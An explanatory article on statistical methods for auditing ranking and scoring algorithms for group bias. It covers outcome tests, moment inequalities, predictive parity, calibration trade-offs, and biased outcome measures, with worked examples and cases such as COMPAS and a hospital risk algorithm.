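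Whenever the data satisfy all the inequalities, some unbiased ranker could have produced them. Roth and colleagues prove this by constructing such a ranker.

1. For each pattern of groups in the data, record the outcomes at each rank.
2. Imagine a ranker who receives a signal about each candidate that amounts to "this one belongs at rank r in pattern g", and nothing else. Each pattern's signal arrives as often as that pattern appears in the data.
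3. This ranker expects the candidate marked for rank r to do as well as the candidates at that rank did in the data, on average. By the inequalities, those averages never rise as one moves down the list. The observed order is therefore the best one available to this ranker.

The imaginary ranker reproduces the full distribution of outcomes as well as the averages, so an auditor gains nothing by looking at medians or variances instead. Economists call such conditions sharp because they use all the relevant information in the data.

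In *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023) attribute the test's weakness to the auditor not knowing which placements were close calls. If the auditor did know, any average gap in outcomes between those neighbours would reveal bias. When the data don't identify the close calls, the inequality may be the most an auditor can establish.

Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of fairness, while failing it is fairly strong evidence of a problem. The ill-informed ranker in the example was unbiased, but a lack of information can't excuse the ranker who put every woman second, who should have put the women first even if they knew only the candidates' genders. As with Hull's reading of the test for judges, though, a failure doesn't show what caused the problem.

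### Features the auditor can see

Auditors sometimes know part of what the ranker knew. A job site's records might include each candidate's years of experience but not the text of the CV. The swapping argument then works separately for each value of the known features, x, and the requirement becomes

E[Y_a − Y_b | G = g, X = x] ≥ 0.

In the example, an auditor who can single out the 0.55 women will detect the smaller penalty, 0.1. Under it, these women always rank second, below men whose values are 0.05 lower. The 0.3 women no longer mask this gap because they are compared separately.

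The feature must be one that the ranker had at the time of ranking. An auditor who later learned which women were the 0.55s, for example from a skills test, would find the same gap of −0.05 in the lists of the unbiased but ill-informed ranker. That ranker couldn't have deliberately swapped the man with the woman whenever she was a 0.55, so the gap shows a lack of information and not bias. Auditors with rich data have to be careful, since a company's records may include facts from after the ranking.

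A feature with many values, such as age, produces a separate inequality for each value. Canay, Illanes and Velez (2023), in *A User's Guide for Inference in Models Defined by Moment Inequalities*, multiply the quantity in each inequality by a nonnegative function of the feature and test the overall average. For example, the function could equal 1 for candidates in their thirties and 0 for everyone else, so that the auditor tests a whole age band at once. This is simple but can lose information. If the ranker treats 31-year-old women unfairly and 38-year-old women fairly, the average over the band may show no sign of bias.

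### Longer lists

Longer lists also help, because neighbours' expected outcomes are closer together. If J expected outcomes are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, neighbours under a fair ranker differ by 1/(J + 1) on average.

Suppose the ranker penalises women by τ, and men's and women's expected outcomes follow the same uniform distribution. Away from the ends of the list, neighbours' scores after the penalty still differ by about 1/J. A man directly above a woman therefore has an expected outcome about 1/J − τ higher than hers, and a woman directly above a man has one about 1/J + τ higher than his. The man's lead becomes negative once τ exceeds 1/J, so the test can detect penalties above roughly 0.1 in a list of ten and 0.01 in a list of a hundred.

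The same thing happens in the worked example when the lists are longer. Suppose each list has ten men and ten women, three of the women are 0.8s, and the penalty is still 0.1. The ranker puts the three 0.8 women first, then the ten men, then the other seven women, with the 0.55s above the 0.3s. The woman directly below the last man is now a 0.55 unless all seven are 0.3s, which happens in one list in 128. She averages 0.548, compared with 0.5 for the last man, so the test detects a penalty that it missed in lists of two.

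A longer list helps only if the added candidates fill gaps between the existing ones. If a job has five strong applicants and a site adds 95 unqualified ones, the top of the list is as sparse as before. Longer lists also require many more comparisons, which makes the statistical analysis harder.

### Testing one comparison

For a single pair of ranks and a single pattern, the auditor collects all lists with that pattern, subtracts the lower-ranked candidate's outcome from the higher-ranked candidate's in each, and averages the differences. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average is further below zero than chance would explain. The test is one-sided because a positive average, however large, is no sign of bias.

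Suppose an auditor finds 900 lists with a man directly above a woman at ranks 1 and 2. The man's lead averages −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.7 across lists. The standard error is 0.7/√900, or about 0.023, so the average is 2.1 standard errors below zero. If the true average were zero, a result this low would occur less than 2% of the time.

Gaps of this size take a lot of data to detect. When outcomes are recorded as success or failure, a test at the usual 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting the penalty of 0.35 in a sample of 1,200 lists. Detecting the penalty of 0.1 by looking only at the 0.55 women would take about 3,700 lists for the same chance, since only a third of lists contain one.

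The basic method treats lists as independent, but they often aren't, because one viewer may open many lists or one candidate may appear in several. Roth and colleagues note that the method extends to clustered data, in which such groups of lists share influences.

### A billion patterns

The theory requires a separate comparison for every pattern of groups, and a list of 30 people from two groups has 2³⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.07 billion. A t-test needs many lists with the same pattern, but an auditor with a million lists would have only about one list for every thousand patterns.

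Roth and colleagues therefore ignore most of the pattern. When they compare ranks 4 and 5, for example, they classify lists only by the groups of the two candidates at those ranks. This leaves four combinations for each pair of neighbouring ranks, so a list of 30, which has 29 such pairs, gives 116 inequalities.

The shortcut can't make an unbiased ranker fail, except by chance, because each new average combines averages that must all be at least zero. It can make a biased ranker pass, though, if unfair treatment in some patterns is offset by fair treatment in others. Roth and colleagues suspect that the shortcut misses little bias, because they think the outcomes at two ranks depend mostly on who is there and not on the rest of the list. That seems plausible for many searches, but they don't test it.

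### When neighbours are enough

Their second shortcut is to compare only neighbouring ranks. With whole patterns, these comparisons imply all the others. If rank 1 does at least as well as rank 2 in lists with pattern g, and rank 2 does at least as well as rank 3 in those same lists, then rank 1 does at least as well as rank 3 in them too.

The addition works because both averages come from the same lists. If the auditor sorts lists only by the groups of the two candidates being compared, the comparisons of ranks 1 and 2 and of ranks 2 and 3 can use different lists, and the argument fails. An example with three equally common kinds of list is enough to show this.

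| Groups, from the top | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, woman, man | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Woman, woman, woman | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Man, woman, man | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In lists with two women and then a man, the ranker gets the order exactly backwards and puts the strongest candidate, the man, last. But every comparison of neighbours looks fine:

- At ranks 1 and 2, a woman above a woman occurs in the first two kinds of list. The leads are −0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.05.
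- A man above a woman at those ranks occurs only in the third kind, with a lead of 0.2.
- At ranks 2 and 3, a woman above a man occurs in the first and third kinds. The leads are again −0.1 and 0.2, with an average of 0.05.
- A woman above a woman at those ranks occurs only in the all-women lists, with a lead of 0.2.

Comparing ranks 1 and 3 directly reveals the ranker's bias. A woman at rank 1 with a man at rank 3 occurs only in the first kind of list, and she trails him by 0.2. Grouping the lists by their whole pattern would also have revealed it.

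Roth and colleagues use both shortcuts together and describe comparing neighbouring ranks as equivalent to comparing all ranks, but the two are equivalent only for whole patterns. A failed test is still valid, because an unbiased ranker satisfies every inequality they check. However, a ranker can pass their test and still fail when the same two-group sorting is used to compare more distant ranks.

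An auditor can also test pairs of ranks that aren't adjacent, but a list of 30 has 435 pairs in all, which raises the number of inequalities from 116 to 1,740. Most of the added inequalities will help little in detecting bias, because candidates far apart in a list usually differ a great deal in merit and a modest penalty won't reverse the gap.

### Testing many comparisons at once

Separate t-tests can help find where in a list the problem lies, but they can't serve as an overall test. If 116 true averages were all exactly zero and the tests were independent, at least one test at the 5% level would almost certainly reject zero by chance. A joint test keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

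To include all the comparisons in one test, Roth and colleagues give every list a value for each comparison. The value is the difference between the two candidates' outcomes if they belong to the groups being compared, and zero otherwise. Each inequality then applies to the average of these values over all the lists.

Canay, Illanes and Velez recommend a joint test that uses only the worst result. The auditor works out how many standard errors each average falls below zero, takes the largest, and compares it with a critical value. That value is hard to choose because the chance that at least one average looks bad by luck grows with the number of averages close to zero, which the auditor doesn't know.

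The simplest solution is to assume the worst case, in which every true average is exactly zero. Statisticians call the result a least-favourable critical value. For k inequalities, n lists and a 5% risk of a false alarm, it is

c = z / √(1 − z²/n),

where z is the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.05/k. When n is large, c is practically the same as z. A single inequality needs a result 1.64 standard errors below zero, 116 inequalities need 3.33, and 1,740 need 4.02.

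The earlier result of 2.1 standard errors was enough on its own, but it falls well short when it is the worst of 116. The auditor would need about 2,200 lists with a man directly above a woman, instead of 900, for the same gap of −0.05 to reach 3.33 standard errors.

But the critical value grows slowly with the number of inequalities. Testing all 29 pairs of neighbours in each of the billion patterns would involve about 31 billion inequalities, but the formula gives a critical value of only about 7. The obstacle is that almost every pattern would have no lists, and the normal approximation behind the formula fails for a pattern with only one or two lists.

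The comparisons also overlap. The candidate at rank 5, for example, is compared with those at ranks 4 and 6. *Inference on causal and structural parameters using many moment inequalities* (2013) develops tests for very large sets of inequalities without assuming anything about how the inequalities are correlated, so the tests suit overlapping comparisons.

*A Random Attention Model* (2017) notes that assuming the worst case can severely reduce a test's power when one or two inequalities fail and the others hold by a wide margin, which here means that most averages are clearly positive. Rankings that penalize women are likely to fit this pattern. Women ranked directly above men have had to overcome the penalty, so they lead by more than they would under a fair ranker, and those inequalities hold easily.

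One remedy is to drop the comparisons that aren't in doubt. In Canay, Illanes and Velez's version, an auditor with 116 inequalities would drop those in which the higher-ranked candidate leads by more than about 8.6 standard errors. The auditor then recalculates the critical value for the rest, with a small adjustment in case the first step dropped the wrong ones. If 29 inequalities remain, the critical value falls from 3.33 to 2.94.

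That gain is useful but modest. Canay, Illanes and Velez cite Timothy Armstrong's finding that a test based on the worst result is close to optimal even with the least-favourable critical value. The warning about lost power therefore matters more for tests that add up the failures across all the inequalities, because their critical values grow faster as inequalities are added.

*Inference for Linear Conditional Moment Inequalities* (Andrews, Roth and Pakes, 2019) instead adjusts the critical value to the data, so that inequalities satisfied by a wide margin have little influence on the test result. The paper also combines this method with the least-favourable one, and the combination performed especially well in its simulations.

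## Testing for bias when the auditor sees the scores

A ranker who takes 0.1 off every woman's score can pass a test that uses only the order of each list. An auditor who also has the scores can detect more, because a score shows how well the ranker expected a candidate to do. If women and men with the same score don't do equally well, the ranker has underrated one group relative to the other.

Yu and Saint-Jacques built this test for pointwise algorithms, whose scores mean the same in every query. They start from LinkedIn's stated aim of equal opportunities for equally qualified candidates. An opportunity is something the platform controls, such as a notification or a place in a list. Whether anyone responds is the outcome. Candidates with the same score get the same opportunity on average, so the aim comes down to equal scores. If q is a candidate's true qualification and s is the score,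 then

q_i = q_j should imply s_i = s_j.

Nobody observes q, so the auditor compares average outcomes at each score instead:

E[Y | s, group 1] = E[Y | s, group 2].

This condition is called predictive parity. According to Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, LinkedIn uses it as the default definition of equal treatment wherever an algorithm allocates scarce opportunities.

### Where to compare the groups

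LinkedIn's InstaJob feature notifies members about a new job posting when their score for the job is above a common threshold. This threshold is the decision's only margin, so the auditor compares outcomes for women and men who scored just above it. If the women do better, the algorithm has underrated women, and some women who weren't notified were probably better prospects than some men who were.

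DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* that this comparison assumes candidates below the threshold would have done worse than those at it. If the auditor has no outcomes for the candidates below the threshold, they may have to test this assumption by giving the opportunity to some of those candidates at random.

In a ranking, a slightly higher score can move a candidate up from anywhere in the list, so every score is a margin, and the two groups' outcomes must match at every score they share. A gap in either direction violates this condition, whereas the order-only test requires only that an average be at least zero.

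COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, can pass an outcome test that compares defendants by race and fail one that compares them by gender. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) reports that in Broward County, Florida, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of seven were later rearrested. But Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five.

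The condition requires the groups to have the same average outcome at each score, but that average need not match the score. An algorithm that overrates everyone by 0.1 satisfies it. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that an algorithm that reports 1 − r for a person whose true risk is r also satisfies it, even though it ranks people in reverse order of risk.

Predictive parity also has a loophole when the groups share no scores. DiCiccio and colleagues imagine a lender's algorithm that gives every man a default risk below one half and every woman a risk of one half or more. No man and woman have the same score, so predictive parity holds whatever the default rates are. They therefore also require that a higher-scored candidate from one group not have a lower expected outcome than a lower-scored candidate from the other.

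This addition detects the hidden penalty of 0.1 in the example where men's expected outcome is always 0.5 and women's is 0.3, 0.55 or 0.8. The penalised women score 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7, and the men are all scored accurately at 0.5, so no woman has the same score as a man. But the women who score 0.45 succeed 55% of the time, while the men ranked above them succeed 50% of the time. The unbiased but ill-informed ranker produces the same lists, so the auditor needs the scores to tell the two rankers apart. That ranker would give the women with expected outcomes of 0.3 and 0.55 the same score, 0.425, which matches their 42.5% success rate.

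### The regression within score deciles

Few candidates have exactly the same score. Yu and Saint-Jacques therefore sort candidates into ten bands of equal size, or deciles, and fit a separate regression in each:

Y = α + β₁·Female + β₂·Unknown + γ·s + ε.

Female equals 1 for women, Unknown equals 1 for members whose gender LinkedIn doesn't know, and each is 0 otherwise. Men are the baseline, so β₁ is the average amount by which women do better than men with the same score in that decile. A positive β₁ means the algorithm underrates women relative to men.

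The regression includes the term γ·s because scores vary within a decile. Suppose a decile runs from 0.40 to 0.50, and the women in it average 0.47 while the men average 0.43. Even with perfect scores, the women's average outcome would be 0.04 higher. The γ·s term accounts for that difference, so β₁ stays at zero. The term assumes a straight-line relationship between score and outcome within the decile, but an auditor can fit a more flexible curve.

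Narrower bands compare people with more similar scores, but each band holds fewer people. Suppose an audit covers 100,000 men and 100,000 women, spread evenly over the bands, and about 10% of candidates succeed. To be distinguishable from chance, the gap between men's and women's success rates within a band must be about 0.8 percentage points with ten bands and about 2.6 points with a hundred.

The auditor also has to correct for running ten tests, one per decile. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each decile's test would have to meet a 0.5% level.

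### Candidates who appear many times

An ordinary regression treats every appearance in a list as separate evidence, but some people appear thousands of times. DiCiccio and colleagues designed a formal test for this. They replace the bands with a weighted average of outcomes around each score s:

f(s) = Σ_m (1/n_m) Σ_i Y_mi K((S_mi − s)/h) / Σ_m (1/n_m) Σ_i K((S_mi − s)/h).

The auditor calculates this separately for each group. Person m appears n_m times, with score S_mi and outcome Y_mi on appearance i. The function K gives less weight to appearances whose scores are far from s. The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls, so it serves the same purpose as the width of a band. Dividing by n_m stops people who appear often from dominating the average.

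The paper proves that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples if h shrinks, but not too fast, as the number of people grows. An auditor can then compare the groups at a fixed set of scores and apply the Bonferroni correction.

People who appear many times in the data can distort the results of an outcome test. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated 50,000 observations for each of two groups, with group 1 doing slightly worse than group 2 at the same score. They then added ten people to group 1, each with 1,000 observations and unusually good outcomes. When the analysis treated all observations as independent, group 1 appeared to do better at most scores. The test that weighted people equally recovered the original pattern.

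The reversal occurs because the two analyses use different weights, so one describes the average person and the other the average appearance. DiCiccio and colleagues prefer the average person, giving the example of wealthier patients who take a screening test more often and so accumulate negative results. For a ranking, there is a case for the average appearance, because the algorithm assigns a place each time a person appears. The paper also provides a version for the average appearance, which still accounts for the dependence between one person's appearances.

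Many platforms rank by a weighted total of predictions of several actions, such as clicks and comments. The auditor should test that total itself. DiCiccio and colleagues show that each prediction can be right on average for its own outcome while the total is wrong, because the errors in one prediction may be related to another prediction. If that happens in one group and not in the other, the total can fail the test even though every component passes.

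### An older rule for aptitude tests

Researchers on educational testing reached much the same condition in the 1960s. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias* (journal version 1968), called an aptitude test biased against a group if its predictions for that group were consistently too low, and biased in the group's favour if they were consistently too high. Cleary compared the scores of Black and white students on the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), a US college entrance test, with their later grades at three colleges. At two of them, the line relating scores to grades did not differ significantly between the groups. At the third, the scores predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, which Cleary classed as a slight bias in their favour.

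Cleary's rule compares straight lines over the whole range of scores, whereas predictive parity compares averages at each score. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, therefore treat the two as equivalent only when scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. Yu and Saint-Jacques' regressions are close to Cleary's method with ten short lines instead of one long one.

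In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed a rival rule, under which the number selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. The same year Richard Darlington expressed this and other rules as correlations so that they could be compared.

| Rule | Required correlation between group and score |
|---|---|
| Cleary: the same score predicts the same outcome | 0.4 |
| Thorndike: selection in proportion to success | 0.2 |
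| Group is related to the score only through the outcome | 0.1 |
| Score is unrelated to group | 0 |

Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules conflict unless the score predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. Under the rule in the first row, a score that predicts outcomes less well has to follow group membership more closely. If its correlation with the outcome fell to 0.2, its correlation with group would have to be 1, as it would be if everyone got their group's average.

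### Equal precision and equalised odds

Two other conditions are common in audits of algorithms. The first, equal precision, requires the selected members of each group to succeed equally often. Hutchinson and Mitchell, among others, call this condition "predictive parity", so that term can be misleading. Equal precision compares averages over everyone above the cut-off, so it is vulnerable to infra-marginality.

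Yu and Saint-Jacques give an example of a score that underrates group X by 0.2. Both groups have a precision of 0.9, but comparing the groups at each score reveals the bias.

| Score | Group O: selected | Group O: average outcome | Group X: selected | Group X: average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 1.0 | 0 | – |
| All selected | 6 | 0.9 | 6 | 0.9 |

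At both scores the two groups share, candidates from X do better than candidates from O by 0.2. This difference doesn't show up in precision because a larger share of the candidates selected from O are at the very top.

Equalised odds requires scores to have the same distribution in each group among candidates with the same outcome. Yu and Saint-Jacques show that exact scores can fail this test. In their example, the viewer invites every candidate whose qualification is at least 0.6, and the score equals the qualification. Suppose group O has two such candidates at 0.6, one at 0.8 and one at 1.0, while group X has four, five and three at those levels. Half of the invited candidates from O then score 0.6, but only a third of those from X do. The scores fail equalised odds because qualifications are distributed differently among the two groups' invited candidates.

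They also try to show that equalised odds can miss bias, using an example in which an algorithm reverses one group's scores. The example doesn't work, because successful candidates would then tend to score high in one group and low in the other, which would violate equalised odds.

Suppose half of group O and a fifth of group X succeed, and in both groups the algorithm gives a high score to 80% of those who will succeed and 20% of those who won't. Equalised odds holds, but 80% of the high scorers from O succeed, compared with 50% of those from X, so the same score understates O's prospects relative to X's.

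*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that, except in special cases, a score can't both match actual success rates in each group (calibration) and have the same average in both groups among those who succeed and among those who don't. The conflict is weaker for error rates at a cut-off. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) derives the conditions under which calibrated scores can produce equal error rates at any common cut-off, and reports removing the disparities in COMPAS this way.

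Equalising error rates can make scores less accurate, though. Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised false positive rates in the Broward County data by pooling low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and assigning everyone in the pool its average risk. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For Black defendants, accuracy had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57 by the time the rates matched.

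### Equal averages, unequal treatment

Pooling people in this way doesn't violate predictive parity, which exposes a weak step in Yu and Saint-Jacques' argument. They are concerned with equally qualified individuals, but their test uses the average of everyone with the same score.

Suppose group A has equal numbers of candidates with qualifications of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the algorithm gives each a score equal to their qualification. Half of group B have a qualification of 0.3 and half have 0.7, but the algorithm scores them all 0.5. That is the only score both groups receive, and candidates with it succeed half the time in each group, so the algorithm passes the test. It also meets DiCiccio and colleagues' extra requirement about the order of the scores.

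Now put one candidate of each kind in a list and break ties at random.

| Candidate | Average place with these scores | Average place with exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B, 0.7 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A, 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| B, 0.3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| A, 0.3 | 5 | 4.5 |

The strong candidate from B never comes first, although the equally strong candidate from A always does. If recruiters contact only the first person, they will never contact anyone from B. The weak candidate from B gains as many places as the strong one loses, so each group's average place stays at 3, and a benchmark test based on average places would also miss the problem.

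Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same weakness in lending. A bank that wants to avoid Black applicants can score everyone by postcode alone and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank rejects creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

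Ignoring information can also favour a group. In an example from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, a court detains anyone with a risk of at least 30%. Black and white defendants both reoffend 20% of the time. The algorithm sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40% but gives every white defendant a risk of 20%, so the court detains the Black defendants at 40% and no white defendants. Giving everyone in a group the same score helps the group if its average would earn the favourable decision and hurts it otherwise. In a ranking, it keeps the group's best members away from the top.

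This can happen without anyone intending it, for example because the algorithm has less data on group B. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) points out that calibrated scores can be very informative about one group but fail to distinguish between individuals in another, even when the true risks have the same distribution in both. Scores and outcomes alone can't show whether a designer lacked the information, overlooked it or threw it away.

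An algorithm can also meet the stated aim of giving equally qualified people equal scores and still fail the test. For example, an algorithm that gives everyone the same score fails whenever the groups' average outcomes differ.

Researchers in psychological testing have separate names for the two ideas. Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying ability are equally likely to get each score, whatever their group. Predictive invariance means that the same score predicts the same outcome in every group. Olivera Aguilar (2010), in *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors*, notes that researchers used to assume that one implied the other, but later work disproved this. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, concluded that checks based only on observed measures can't generally establish whether measurement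 bias is present. Yu and Saint-Jacques aim for something close to measurement invariance, but their test checks predictive invariance.

The algorithm in the example is therefore biased by LinkedIn's stated aim, because it treats equally qualified people differently, but not by Hull's standard, which requires only accurate predictions from some set of information. The test supports the narrower claim that people with a given score have the same average outcome in each group.

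An auditor who also has the features available to the algorithm can compare outcomes among candidates in B with the same score. If one of the features separates the strong candidates from the weak ones, their outcomes will differ by that feature. The auditor can also train a new model on the features and see whether it predicts better. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* did this for COMPAS's violence scores and, without using race, raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.75, where random guessing gives 0.5.

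The example would also fail a criterion that Hutchinson and Mitchell trace to Jones in 1973. It compares each group's share of the top n candidates by score with its share of the top n by actual performance, for every n. Group B's share of the top places is smaller by score than by performance. But an algorithm that genuinely lacked the data would fail too, so the auditor would still need to investigate the cause.

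### A gap that leaves every list in order

Even a real failure of predictive parity may not have changed the order of any list. If an algorithm underrates women by 0.02 but neighbouring candidates' scores are always at least 0.05 apart, correcting the scores would leave the order unchanged. The order would also stay the same if every candidate in a query belonged to one group.

Pooling queries can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single list. Suppose an algorithm overrates everyone by 0.1 in searches for engineers and scores everyone correctly in searches for nurses. Equal numbers of candidates score 0.5 in each kind of search, and men make up 80% of those engineers and 20% of those nurses. At that score, 40% of the engineers and 50% of the nurses succeed. When the searches are pooled, 42% of the men and 48% of the women succeed, which looks like bias against women.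 But within each search the algorithm makes the same error for everyone, so it ranks the candidates in the right order.

Adding a separate constant for each query to the regression would remove this false signal, because the auditor would then compare only candidates from the same search. As another check, DiCiccio and colleagues suggest re-ranking each list by corrected scores and measuring how far each group moves. That works if the error really depends on group, but in the engineering searches, a correction based on gender alone would lower men's scores by 0.08 and women's by 0.02, moving some women above men with better prospects.

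Opposite errors can also cancel out. If the algorithm underrates women by 0.1 in half of all searches and overrates them by 0.1 in the other half, the pooled gap may be zero even though both kinds of list are in the wrong order. Adding a constant for each query doesn't solve this, because the regression still estimates one average gap across all queries. The auditor has to test different kinds of search separately.

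## What the outcome must measure

Outcome tests treat the recorded outcome as the truth about a candidate. This is safe only if the outcome is what the ranker ought to pursue and the records measure it equally well for every group. If either condition fails, the test can miss a ranking that puts women too low or flag a fair one.

### When the outcome carries the bias

Suppose a job site ranks candidates by their predicted chance of a reply from a recruiter. Recruiters reply to each man with a probability equal to his chance of doing well in the job. They ignore half of the women at random and treat the rest like the men. Each candidate's score equals their actual reply rate.

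| Candidate | Chance of doing well in the job | Score and reply rate | Average place by score | Average place by job chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Man | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Man | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Woman | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Woman | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Woman | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6 | 5.5 |

The men and women are equally qualified, but a woman ranks above a man only when both score 0.4 and she wins the coin toss that breaks the tie. The ranking passes if the auditor uses replies as the outcome. The man and the woman who score 0.4 get replies equally often, so predictive parity holds, and replies never become more frequent down the list. The ranking fails if the outcome is job performance, because that woman would do well 80% of the time and that man 40%.

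The error can also go the other way. If the site instead ranked people by their chance of getting a job, a man with a score of 0.8 would get replies 80% of the time, and a woman with the same score 40% of the time. An auditor who looked only at replies would conclude that the algorithm favoured women.

LinkedIn's job-alert algorithm, InstaJob, predicts an outcome that depends partly on recruiters' behaviour. According to Yu and Saint-Jacques, the version they audited counted an application as 1 if it received attention from the recruiter and as α if it didn't, where α is an undisclosed number between 0 and 1. Not applying counted as 0. Suppose α is 0.2, and a man and an equally qualified woman would each apply half the time. If recruiters give attention to 60% of applications from such men and 30% of applications from such women, his expected outcome is 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.34 and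 hers is 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.22. With a cut-off of 0.3, an accurate algorithm notifies him and not her.

Poor measurement can cause the same problem even when users aren't prejudiced. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British government system for detecting welfare fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the system used inaccurate claims as a proxy, including those that were honest mistakes. If one group makes more honest mistakes, an algorithm that predicts inaccuracies correctly will rank that group's members as more likely to have committed fraud, yet it would pass an outcome test based on inaccuracies.

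### The algorithm's bias and its users' bias

By Yu and Saint-Jacques' definition, the job site's recruiters are biased but its algorithm isn't. They call a recommendation algorithm biased if, on the objective it was given, it underpredicts one group's outcomes relative to another's and so misallocates opportunities. They count it as human bias when recruiters are prejudiced or when women hold back from applying for jobs they could get.

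They separate the kinds of bias because each needs its own remedy. Engineers can correct an algorithm's scores, but sending different notifications won't make a recruiter less prejudiced or a job seeker more confident. Changes to the product might help, such as telling applicants when they are in the top 10% of the pool, or displaying experience and education more prominently than names and photographs.

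This is a good argument for diagnosing the two separately, but a weaker one for leaving the ranking alone. Suppose the recruiters in the example look only at the top three candidates. The strongest woman gets into the top three half the time and gets a reply 40% of the times she does, so her overall reply rate is 20%, against 80% for the equally qualified man. The recruiters' prejudice halves her chances relative to his, and the ranking halves them again. If the site ranked by job chance, recruiters would always see her and her reply rate would double to 40%, even though the recruiters would be no fairer.

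A platform that measures its success in replies would still count the change as a loss, because the average number of replies per list would fall from 1.8 to 1.65.

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) calls this compounding a "double penalty" and describes how ranking by behaviour can also spread bias to people who don't share it. On a social network, half the users might click on 10% of posts whoever wrote them, while the other half click on 10% of posts by their own group and 6% of posts by others. An algorithm that can't tell the two kinds of user apart predicts a click rate of 10% for posts by a user's own group and 8% for the rest, so it ranks other groups' posts lower even for the unprejudiced users. The algorithm passes an outcome test on the pooled data, because posts with a predicted rate of 8% do get clicks 8% of the time. An auditor would have to test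 the unprejudiced users separately to find that they click on 10% of those posts.

Prediction can also magnify a small bias. Click rates vary for many reasons that an algorithm can't observe. Its predictions average over these, so group membership explains a larger share of the variation in predictions than in click rates. Agan and colleagues simulate posts whose click rates are 0.01 higher, on average, when the author belongs to the user's own group. In their simulation, a random own-group post has a higher click rate than a random out-group post about 56% of the time, but a higher predicted click rate about 76% of the time. The predictions are right on average for both groups, so this algorithm too would pass a test based on clicks.

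Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues at LinkedIn concede part of the objection, writing that choosing predictive parity may only maintain the status quo and may unintentionally harm under-represented members. They describe choosing it as a "conscious choice". LinkedIn addresses unequal results through separate product changes, such as telling recruiters that women are under-represented in their search.

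They also argue that equal treatment ensures that the algorithm doesn't compound society's bias, but this doesn't follow when the outcome is the behaviour of biased users. In the example with six candidates, an algorithm that satisfied predictive parity turned a twofold gap in replies into a fourfold one.

### One score and two outcomes

The clearest real case comes from American hospitals, which use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

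The algorithm doesn't use race. It predicts how much a patient's care will cost in the coming year, which the hospital treated as a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues had records of both cost and health, so they could judge the score by both outcomes.

| Outcome | Where on the score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | Median | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost of care | Top 5% | $35,541 | $34,059 |
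| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm roughly satisfies predictive parity when the outcome is cost, but clearly fails it when the outcome is illness, because Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Both results hold because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, although all the patients had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, doctors' attitudes and distrust of the medical system.

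Diagnoses depend on access to care, so a count of chronic conditions could understate how ill Black patients were. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings are less affected by this problem, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol.

To measure the effect on admissions, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups' marginal patients were equally ill. This correction raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

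They then trained new algorithms on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second algorithm was worse for anyone who cares mainly about spending, because its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

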